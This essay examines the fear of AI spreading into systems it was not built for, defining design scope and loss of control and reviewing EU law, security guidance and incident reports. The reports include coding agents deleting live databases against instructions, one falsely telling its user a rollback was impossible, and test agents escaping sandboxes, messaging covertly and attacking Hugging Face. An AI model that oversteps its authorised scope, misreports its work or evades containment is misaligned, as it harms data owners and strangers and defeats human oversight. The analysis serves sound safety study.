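# The fear that AI will spread into complex systems it was not built for, and the evidence on today's models

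## What the fear claims, and what "outside its design scope" means

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, from writing text and code to operating a computer. People already use it in healthcare, education, law and software development, often inside systems that are much older than the technology. Some people fear that AI will spread into systems it was not designed for, such as power grids, markets, hospitals or other companies' computers, and do damage that people cannot stop in time. Popular writing calls this AI "running amok" or "going rogue". Others reply that today's models are too limited to do this, that they depend on people for everything they do, and that the fear is part of the hype around AI.

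Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "designed to work". A system can be within its design under one meaning and outside it under another, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

### Models, agents, tools and sandboxes

A model is the trained core of an AI product. Developers train it rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They run very large amounts of text, images or sound through a network of simple connected units and adjust the strength of the connections when the output is wrong, until the network also does well on new material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links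 to other applications. One company may build the model and another the system, so the people who decide what a product can access are often not the people who trained its model.

A tool is any program or service that a model can operate, such as a web browser, a database, an e-mail account or a command line (a text window for giving a computer instructions). The model writes text in an agreed format that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. When a model has tools, its mistakes take effect at once instead of waiting for a person to act on them, unless the surrounding software blocks or delays them.

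An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools. Given a task, it calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it stops, whether or not it has finished the task. The word has no legal definition. In its published answers to questions about the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence in force since August 2024, the European Commission reports broad agreement only that an agent takes in input from its surroundings and carries out actions that may affect them. The harm an agent could do depends heavily on where someone deploys it. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, which resources and channels the agent can access, and which actions it is permitted to take.

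A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Developers use one to let an agent run untested code or attack imitation targets, expecting that nothing outside will be harmed. The isolation may or may not work in a given case. In the AI Act, by contrast, an "AI regulatory sandbox" is a scheme in which a public authority supervises companies while they develop and test AI systems, sometimes in real-world conditions.

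Developers often test a model with its safeguards reduced to find out what it could do at worst. Such a test does not by itself show the behavior of a deployed model, which is one that customers can use and that has its normal safeguards in place.

### The fear as an argument

Put as an argument, the fear has four premises:

1. A general-purpose system has no fixed field of use.
2. It can enter systems for which nobody built it, because people connect it to them or because it goes there itself.
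3. Complex systems can turn a small error into a large one.
4. People may not stop it in time.

The full fear depends on all four. For instance, if the systems around an agent in the wrong place did not magnify its errors, the agent could still do harm, but the harm would stay local.

A general-purpose system has no fixed field of use, almost by definition. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can do many different kinds of task well, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. A model's makers can forbid some uses by contract, but the contract doesn't limit what the model is able to do.

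The premise about entry covers two different events. A hospital or bank may connect a model to its own software, which is ordinary business, and the relevant question is what checks it made beforehand. Or an agent may get into a system by its own actions, through a weak password or a gap in a sandbox, as agents under test did in several incidents in 2026. Evidence that businesses connect AI to old systems doesn't show that agents break into them, or vice versa.

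Whether an error is magnified depends on the surrounding system, whatever caused the error. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when its parts affect each other so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND. They warn that as AI moves into essential services, a critical failure could disrupt whole networks of them.

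The last premise does not require a system that resists people. People can also fail to stop a system because they do not notice the problem, because nobody on duty has the authority to switch it off, or because the damage takes seconds. Popular versions of the fear tend to assume resistance. In *AI Goes Rogue*, an older article for general readers, a program becomes sentient, sees no reason to obey inferior minds, and uses its access to financial, security and communications systems to crash markets and launch missiles. None of the four premises requires sentience or intelligence above the human level, so a mediocre program with access it should not have could satisfy them all.

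### What the replies deny

The reply that present models are too limited conflates capability (what a system can do at all), reliability (how often it succeeds) and disposition (what it tends to try). Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research from before December 2025, judged that agents still lost track of long tasks and lacked the sustained autonomy that a loss of control would require. They also reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement needs regular revision.

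Limits of this kind address only part of the argument. They make an agent less likely to get into a power company's computers unaided, but the company can still connect the agent, and low reliability then increases the danger.

Others argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips, accounts, instructions and permissions, and that whoever supplies these can withdraw them. If that is right, it counts strongly against the premise that people may not stop an AI system in time. But withdrawing them works only if someone notices the trouble, has the authority to cut the supply and can do so before the damage occurs. The people the system depends on are also the ones who connect it to the hospital or the grid.

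The charge of hype is different because it concerns what people say about the systems, not the systems themselves. Hype means public claims about a technology's benefits or harms that go beyond the evidence. If a company exaggerated the danger of its product because danger sounds impressive, that would be a good reason to distrust the company's own account of the product, which matters a great deal where the company is the only source. It would not change whether the four premises are true. *AI Goes Rogue* replies to the fear by calling the idea that general intelligence will emerge from machines taught to play games or solve linguistic puzzles "pure speculation". This is a claim about what systems can become, which evidence about systems can settle, though people easily mistake it for the charge of hype.

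### Three meanings of "outside its design scope"

In one sense, a system is outside its design scope when it meets something unlike its training data. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was still in the game it was built for and broke no rule; only the coin's position was new. Researchers can say exactly what is new to a small agent in a simple game, but they usually can't for a general-purpose model, because its training data include an immense number of examples from across the internet and nobody can list what is missing. Unfamiliarity is also a matter of degree, so there is no exact point at which a situation falls outside the design scope.

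A second meaning of "outside its design scope" is outside the system's intended purpose. The AI Act defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific setting and conditions of use, as shown by its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. It can therefore change the intended purpose quickly by rewriting those documents, without changing the model. The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

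The remaining meaning is about authorised scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the people in charge have approved for a given task. An action on a system outside that set is out of scope, whatever the reason for it. Technical permission is not the same as approval. An employee who lends a colleague a master key to fetch one file has not approved a search of the building, and someone who gives an agent a powerful password has not approved everything the password allows. People also cannot approve actions on systems that are not theirs. A tester may let an agent attack the tester's own machines, but only the owner of another machine can consent to an attack on it.

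In automated driving, engineers define the design scope in advance. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather, time of day, and sometimes a particular district of a city. If a system designed for dry motorways in daylight cannot handle a snowy farm track, the fault lies with whoever lets it run there, not with the design. The domain can serve as all three boundaries at once, because engineers collect data and test within it, the manufacturer documents it, and the software can refuse to engage outside it.

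### Can a system built for no particular use have one?

General-purpose AI has no such domain, and this has been a problem for the law. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces "intended purpose" to European product safety law and finds it a poor fit for systems like ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, which have no specific purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this difficulty for "high-risk" uses, which carry extra duties under the Act because they could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude these uses, the Commission will treat them as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses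 in the terms of service does not exclude them if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users define the intended purpose of a system like ChatGPT in the regulatory sense, because they determine its specific use. The wording of the Act favours the Commission, because it ties the purpose to what the provider intends and publishes. But according to the draft, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. The dispute remains legally unresolved. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, as Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports, but the guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

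On the Commission's reading, if a provider sells a system for everything, hardly any use lies outside its purpose, so the complaint that nobody designed it for hospitals fails legally. The complaint still holds as an engineering matter, because nobody has tested the system on everything. A broad stated purpose settles who is responsible for a use, but a hospital can't infer from it how the system will behave on its wards.

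The authorised scope avoids this puzzle because it belongs to a task, not a model. Each time people give a general-purpose system a task, they can specify what it may access or change, as precisely as they like. So a system built for no particular use can still have a design scope in this sense, if someone defines one. Often people define it only in part, and their instructions don't cover the action that later causes trouble.

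### Three invented cases

Suppose a hospital uses a deployed chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency. Suppose a software firm gives a deployed coding agent access to a database that customers are using, and the agent deletes a table it classified as a duplicate. And suppose a laboratory tests an unreleased agent by having it break into simulated computers in a sandbox, and the agent enters a stranger's server through a gap in the sandbox.

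| Case | Unlike the training data? | Outside the intended purpose? | Outside the authorised scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage chatbot | In part | Depends on the provider's documents | No, if the hospital approved the use |
| Coding agent | Probably not | No | Depends on the instructions |
| Testing agent | Probably not | No settled purpose yet | Yes |

Medical text is plentiful, so much of what the triage chatbot reads will resemble its training data, though a ward's own abbreviations or a rare illness may not. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the provider has excluded medical decisions throughout its documents, the hospital is using the chatbot outside its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. If the provider's advertising shows nurses using the product, the Commission would treat the same use as within the intended purpose, even though the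 chatbot is identical. In both cases, staff brought the chatbot into triage by asking it questions; it did not spread there by itself. If one nurse had done this on a private phone without approval, that nurse would have taken it outside the hospital's authorised scope.

The coding agent was doing the work its maker sells it for, using commands that are routine in its training data. Whether it left its scope depends on what the firm asked it to do. If the firm asked why a report was running slowly, the deletion was out of scope. If the firm asked it to remove duplicates, the deletion was a mistake within its scope. In both cases the password allowed the deletion and the customers lose the same data. A record of harm done by AI agents is therefore not enough by itself to show that they left their scope.

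For the testing agent, the authorised scope gives a clear answer, while the other two meanings give almost none. The laboratory approved attacks on imitation computers and had no power to approve an attack on somebody else's computer. If the agent's log showed that it treated the server as part of the exercise, that would help explain the event and might affect who deserves blame, but the action would still be out of scope. The laboratory would have wanted a safe stop, in which the agent halts and reports that it cannot do the task within its authorised scope.

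The Act's definitions help little with this last case. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reprints the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, contains a matching exemption for testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unplanned leak from a sandbox fits that definition poorly. Other laws, such as those against breaking into computers, still apply.

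### Accident, misuse and the unwanted goal

The cases also differ in how the harm comes about. An accident is harm from an error that nobody wanted. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a working system. The Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader and includes well-meant use outside what the provider's documents describe. Misalignment is the usual word for a system pursuing an unwanted goal, which means that it works competently towards something its developers or users did not intend. A "goal" here is a pattern in what the system does and implies nothing about consciousness.

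Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which misalignment can arise. Developers may set a goal that poorly matches the one they intended. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from sound training, as the coin agent did. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, treat "pure malfunctions" as a trigger for loss of control separate from misalignment, one that might remain even if every system pursued the right goals.

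The two can look alike from the outside. The agent may have deleted the table through a simple error, or because its training rewarded finishing tasks more than being careful. Only further tests of the same agent in varied situations could show which.

The best-known account of how AI might go rogue is broader than either. It is *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an essay from the time of GPT-4 by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The essay defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle reach human-level intelligence. He argues that a computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because its copies could pool their experience and read far faster. He adds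 that developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that an autonomous, goal-directed and superintelligent AI could exist, and that it would be potentially rogue unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

Bengio then lists routes by which such a system might come about:

- Someone who wants mass death builds it, or instructs it, on purpose.
- A system with a harmless goal adopts dangerous subgoals, such as gathering computing power or removing obstacles.
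- A system finds a way to feed itself its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, and protecting that supply displaces everything else.
- Competition between companies and between armies favours ever more autonomous systems, so that caution loses out without anyone having decided against it.

He acknowledges the objection that a rogue AI could exist without it following that one will, and that researchers may learn to align such systems well. He answers that they have not learned it yet, and that a large difference in power could magnify even a slight misalignment. He is careful to claim only that a rogue AI could exist, but this is also the argument's weak point. His definition makes any sufficiently powerful autonomous system potentially rogue if its good behaviour is not guaranteed, so calling a system potentially rogue does not predict what it will do. His remark that language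 models had little or no agency described the models of the time. His argument also depends on superintelligence, which the four premises do not mention.

"Running amok" is best reserved for a system that keeps acting outside its authorised scope while the people responsible fail to stop it. This includes pursuing an unwanted goal, as well as accidents in which an agent keeps going, such as a testing agent that moves from one stranger's server to the next. It excludes misuse in which the system is still following its user's directions, and a wrong answer from a triage chatbot, however serious. But a wrong answer that passes unchecked through a crowded hospital could satisfy all four premises of the argument behind the fear. That argument therefore covers more than AI running amok, and showing that no AI has run amok would not refute it.

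### When control counts as lost

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain or stop an AI system. Published definitions roughly agree on this but differ on how bad and how lasting the situation must be. Somani and colleagues describe it as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closest to the idea of authorised scope. It defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from "authorized constraints" that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. Under this definition, the testing agent has diverged as soon as it enters the stranger's server, but control is not lost if the laboratory can cut it off and undo what it did.

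Stix and colleagues compare many such definitions and find no agreed meaning. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, counts control as lost only when there is no clear path to regaining it. Under a bill that the United States senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, it is enough that a system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. Read literally, the bill would count the coding agent's deletion as a loss of control if the firm had asked only for a diagnosis. A definition this wide invites false alarms, and Stix and colleagues expect those to make people sceptical about the serious cases.

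Their own proposal sorts events by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The case of the stranger's server would be a deviation if the server's owner and the laboratory shut the agent out quickly. Fears about grids and hospitals are mostly about bounded loss of control, while much of the talk of rogue AI is about the strict kind.

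*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It separates control from alignment, because a misaligned system can remain under control if the safety measures around it hold. It also adopts a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that bypass or oppose human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until nobody understands those decisions well enough to intervene.

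For the active kind, they examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation in models from mid-2025 or earlier, and rated the evidence "weakly plausible". Much of that evidence came from artificial test settings. The rating describes the direction and quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Their review leaves out the passive kind, which would occur in a hospital if staff stopped checking the chatbot's rankings because the rankings were usually right.

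## How people connect general-purpose AI to systems it was not built for

The second premise of the fear is that AI will enter systems it was not built for. This often happens because people install it. Several smaller decisions by different people can put a model in charge of a company's payments, even if the company never decides to do so. Each decision can look reasonable to the person who makes it.

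### From release to reliance

The developer makes the first decision when it releases a model for general use. It can test the model for dangerous abilities and common failures, but it can't test the model with every future customer's software. Somani and colleagues point out that detecting warning signs relies on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with little independent validation, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

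A firm links a general-purpose model to its internal data, such as e-mail, contracts or patient records. Either a senior manager or a single employee who wants to try a product may decide to do this. It can be unclear who is responsible for the risk. In June 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI in essential services. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that one participant called AI risk a "hot potato" that executives toss to each other.

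Suppliers sometimes add AI to equipment that customers were buying anyway, so the customers never decide whether to adopt it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, reports that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to demand details in the contract, including where the model runs and how to switch it off.

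Firms that link a model to their data tend not to check what the data contains. An e-mail or web page the model reads may include text a stranger wrote to steer it, a technique security specialists call prompt injection. As long as the model only drafts summaries, the injected text results in a bad summary.

The risk increases when someone gives the model permission to act. Usually the developer or administrator who sets up the agent grants this permission, and nobody checks what it allows beyond the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, for example by letting a calendar assistant read everybody's meetings. In one of their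 invented examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that investigators would have needed.

People then check the AI's work less, usually without anyone deciding that they should. A supervisor who gets fifty approval requests a day from an agent, all of them correct, gets into the habit of clicking "yes". CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that agents' logs can be too long and repetitive to be much use. Older research on partly automated cars supports the concern. MITRE's *The Cult of AI*, an undated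 collection of AI failures from an American non-profit research organisation, cites driving studies in which people paid less attention to the road as automation increased and overestimated how fast they could respond to rare events. A firm may still have a named person approve each action but never test whether that person would catch an error.

Finally, other systems come to rely on the agent's output. The agencies' example of a purchasing agent shows how the steps add up:

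1. An organisation wants purchases to go through with less friction, so it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts.
2. It reviews these permissions once, when it first installs the agent.
3. Over time, other agents start to use the purchasing agent's output and to trust it.
4. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and thereby gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.
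5. The records look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the fraud takes longer to discover.

The example is fictional and cannot show how often such things happen, but it shows how an agent's access can grow without anyone deciding on the overall result. Each team connected its own software to the purchasing agent for its own reasons, and no team was responsible for checking whether the original review still covered the agent with its new connections. The agencies call access beyond what an agent's job requires "scope creep".

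### What the adoption figures count

The US Census Bureau estimated that 22% of American firms were using AI at the end of July 2026. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were "scaling" AI agents, or extending their use of them. People sometimes cite figures like these as evidence that AI is everywhere, including in places where it could do great damage.

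Neither figure measures that, because both count a firm once, whatever it does with the technology. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as an AI user, and so does a water company that lets a model adjust its pumps. McKinsey's figure covers only very large companies, but even a large company can be scaling agents in customer service while keeping them away from its machinery. The two percentages also measure different things in different groups of firms, so the gap between them doesn't show a trend.

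Measuring safety-critical use would require counting systems and recording what each model can control. Crichton and colleagues looked for this information in reports that US government departments prepared after an October 2023 presidential order. The Department of Homeland Security sorted more than 150 uses of AI in essential services into ten categories but did not specify the individual uses. The Department of Energy discussed AI that directs or assists the control of energy infrastructure, but did not state whether it meant generative models (which produce text, images or code) or older predictive ones. The researchers concluded that nobody knew how many organisations in finance, energy and water were using AI, or for what. They found no explicit example of generative AI being used to control physical equipment.

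Since 2024, officials have described the direction of change without giving figures for its size. In December 2025 CISA and its partners wrote that operators typically used large language models (the text-trained models behind most chatbots and agents) in their business networks and predictive models closer to the machinery. By May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors".

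### What governments advise about industrial equipment

Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls something physical, such as a dam, a production line or a building's fire doors. Its failures can injure people, so the authorities treat it separately from office computers. They also distinguish between kinds of AI. Operators have for years used predictive models that learn from sensor readings, for example to spot early signs of wear. The new concern is language models, which can give plausible but false answers.

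On that point the December 2025 guidance is unusually firm. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. They also recommend that operators:

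- ask first whether an established technology would do the job;
- send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access into it;
- test on separate equipment before anything touches the live plant;
- keep a way back to conventional automation or manual operation.

In their worked example, a company wants to predict the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the risk it identifies is replacing parts too early. For such systems, they describe letting the model read the plant's data but not change anything, so an error costs money but does not stop the generator.

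Hospitals have much of the same equipment, and the American Hospital Association (2025) pointed its members to the guidance for their energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems. These systems are a less obvious way for AI to enter a hospital than a triage chatbot, and the people who manage the ventilation may never meet those who assess clinical software.

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards such plants require. A careful operator may therefore have no agreed test to apply.

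The May 2026 guidance on agents goes further and applies to all organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend extending an agent's access and independence in stages, and withdrawing both after failures. Yet they say that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities". If so, some of the organisations they are addressing had gone beyond this advice before it was published.

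The Australian agency has since repeated the message. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. In August it responded to a reported incident in which an agent, working on a user's request, removed another customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person review and approve what their agents do.

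### A deleted database in July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets customers build software by describing what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it and posted the results on social media. The service's AI agent could write code, publish the finished application and change the database behind it. Replit did not cleanly separate the live database from the copies developers use for testing.

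Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was not to change anything in the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent had the technical permission to delete the database, even though doing so was out of scope.

When Lemkin asked about a rollback to an earlier saved state, the agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He later found that the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The Stack noticed that Replit's introductory documentation already described the feature and mentioned database changes. A user who believed the agent could have given up on recoverable data.

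The agent also wrote a confession, saying it had panicked and violated instructions. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the same agent had just given a false answer about the rollback, which was much easier to check than its own reasons. Lemkin said he had told it "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but the count may not refer to the deletion. He said this in a video about several errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people.

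The freeze was only an instruction in a chat. Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke it again seconds after he had posted about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of live and development databases, better rollbacks, and work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Separating the databases means the safety of a user's live data no longer depends on the agent following instructions.

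### The same kind of failure in April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent was working on a task in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system used for testing. It was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and both were publicly available.

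The company stored its data with a hosting provider, Railway. Other programs can send Railway commands through its API if they supply a token, which works like a password. The agent used a token whose broad permissions extended beyond the staging environment. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, one command erased the storage volume without any request for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it took nine seconds and that some of his customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

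Railway later recovered the data. In an explanation quoted by Tom's Hardware, it said that a deletion through the dashboard, the web page that people use, could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and final. Railway has since given both routes the same delay. It had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

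In this case the last step, reliance by others, did the most damage. The car rental firms had not chosen the agent, and nothing suggests they knew about it. They depended on PocketOS, which depended on Railway, so a mistake in a trial copy interrupted their business.

### Ordinary bad engineering, made cheaper

A sceptic could attribute these cases to ordinary carelessness rather than the spread of AI. On this view, somebody issued a password that gave too much access and kept the backups in the wrong place, and would have had the same accident with an older tool.

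Amazon made this argument after an outage at its cloud computing division in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, had reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard's summary of that report. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking costs, in one of two regions in mainland China.

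The two accounts can both be true, since the outage required an agent that chose a drastic repair and a set-up that let it proceed. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Gizmodo, but in this case it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon agrees that the permissions were broader and calls them the cause, while the newspaper's sources emphasize what the agent did with them.

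The sceptic is largely right about remedies. Replit separated its databases, Railway added a delay, and Amazon made review by a second person mandatory for access to live systems. These are old precautions, and none requires a better model. The May 2026 guidance likewise advises organisations to handle AI within their existing cyber security practice. The habit of installing automated systems too early also predates language models. MITRE quotes a 2012 study for the US Defense Department, which found that the military had rushed most of its unmanned systems into use with inadequate support and training.

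The sceptic could add that all three agents were coding tools doing the software work their makers sell them for. The cases are therefore good evidence of careless permissions, but they do little to show that AI is being used in power stations.

Any tool with too much access could delete a database, but an AI agent is more likely to do so than a conventional program. A conventional program deletes a database only if somebody has written a command to delete it. An agent composes its commands as it works, so it may use any permission it has, including those its task doesn't require. This can defeat older precautions. Railway delayed deletions requested by people, in case they changed their minds, but not deletions requested by programs, which was tolerable while programs did only what their authors had planned.

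It is not clear whether agents cause more accidents per change than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do. When its retail website later had several outages, Amazon said that only one involved AI tools and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. But Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed before the meeting the documents were prepared for. The draft may have been mistaken, but Amazon sells AI tools and so has a reason to prefer the corrected version, and neither version can substitute for published accident rates.

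People who take the fear seriously can accept that this is bad engineering and still reply that general-purpose models make it much easier to do. Linking a program to a live database used to require someone who could write the code, and who might also know to keep a test copy. Lemkin built a prototype in a few hours on a plan that started at $25 a month, and Replit's advertising features an operations manager with "0 coding skills". Assessment has not become easier in the same way. CISA and its partners recommend a procedure with named stakeholders, measurable requirements, and trials on test equipment and then on realistic hardware before the system goes live. Many firms will connect a model before assessing it if connecting takes an afternoon and assessment takes months.

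This reasoning is sound, but the gap is unmeasured. Neither the Census Bureau's figure nor McKinsey's measures how many connections exist or what share were assessed beforehand. The reasoning also applies better to offices and cloud services, where the three deletions happened and connecting an agent is now easy, than to industrial plants, where connecting one is often difficult. CISA and its partners list obstacles in plants that include old equipment without standard data formats, proprietary protocols, separated networks and strict timing requirements, and these slow down careless operators as much as careful ones.

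Two routes avoid those obstacles. Suppliers can build the AI into a new controller, so the operator connects it by installing the controller. A language model on the business network can also affect a plant without any link to its controls if engineers follow a maintenance schedule it drafts.

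## How AI agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026

At Replit, PocketOS and Amazon, people had connected the agent to the system it damaged. During 2026, AI companies and testers also disclosed cases in which agents broke or tried to break into systems whose owners had no part in the task and had never given the agents access.

These cases began as cybersecurity tests. Before releasing a model, developers have it attack practice targets to learn how well it could break into computers if a criminal used it. In a common format called capture the flag, the tester hides secret data (the flag) on a practice computer, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Developers usually turn off the filters that make a deployed model refuse such work. An agent that attacked a stranger's computer during such a test was doing the kind of work it had been told to do, but on a target it was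 not authorised to attack.

Some agents broke through a barrier that separated them from the internet, while others had an open connection because somebody had set up the test wrongly. Breaking through a barrier takes far more skill than using an open connection, so a case of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

During a test called ExploitGym in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks may be impossible. Before the incident, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

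Well before the attack, on 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents were using the package service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to delete the agents' messages, and resumed testing. The people who handled the failure did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate.

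On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each in its own sandbox. They were authorised only to attack the practice software for their own tasks and to fetch ordinary packages through the internal service. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work without contact with one another. The agents got around these limits by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

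METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, later studied the agents' records with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to one agent with an impossible task. On the evening of 8 July, that agent set up a shared message board and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board.

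Several models took part in the test, all without the safeguards of a deployed model. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the incident is mostly evidence about a model under test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

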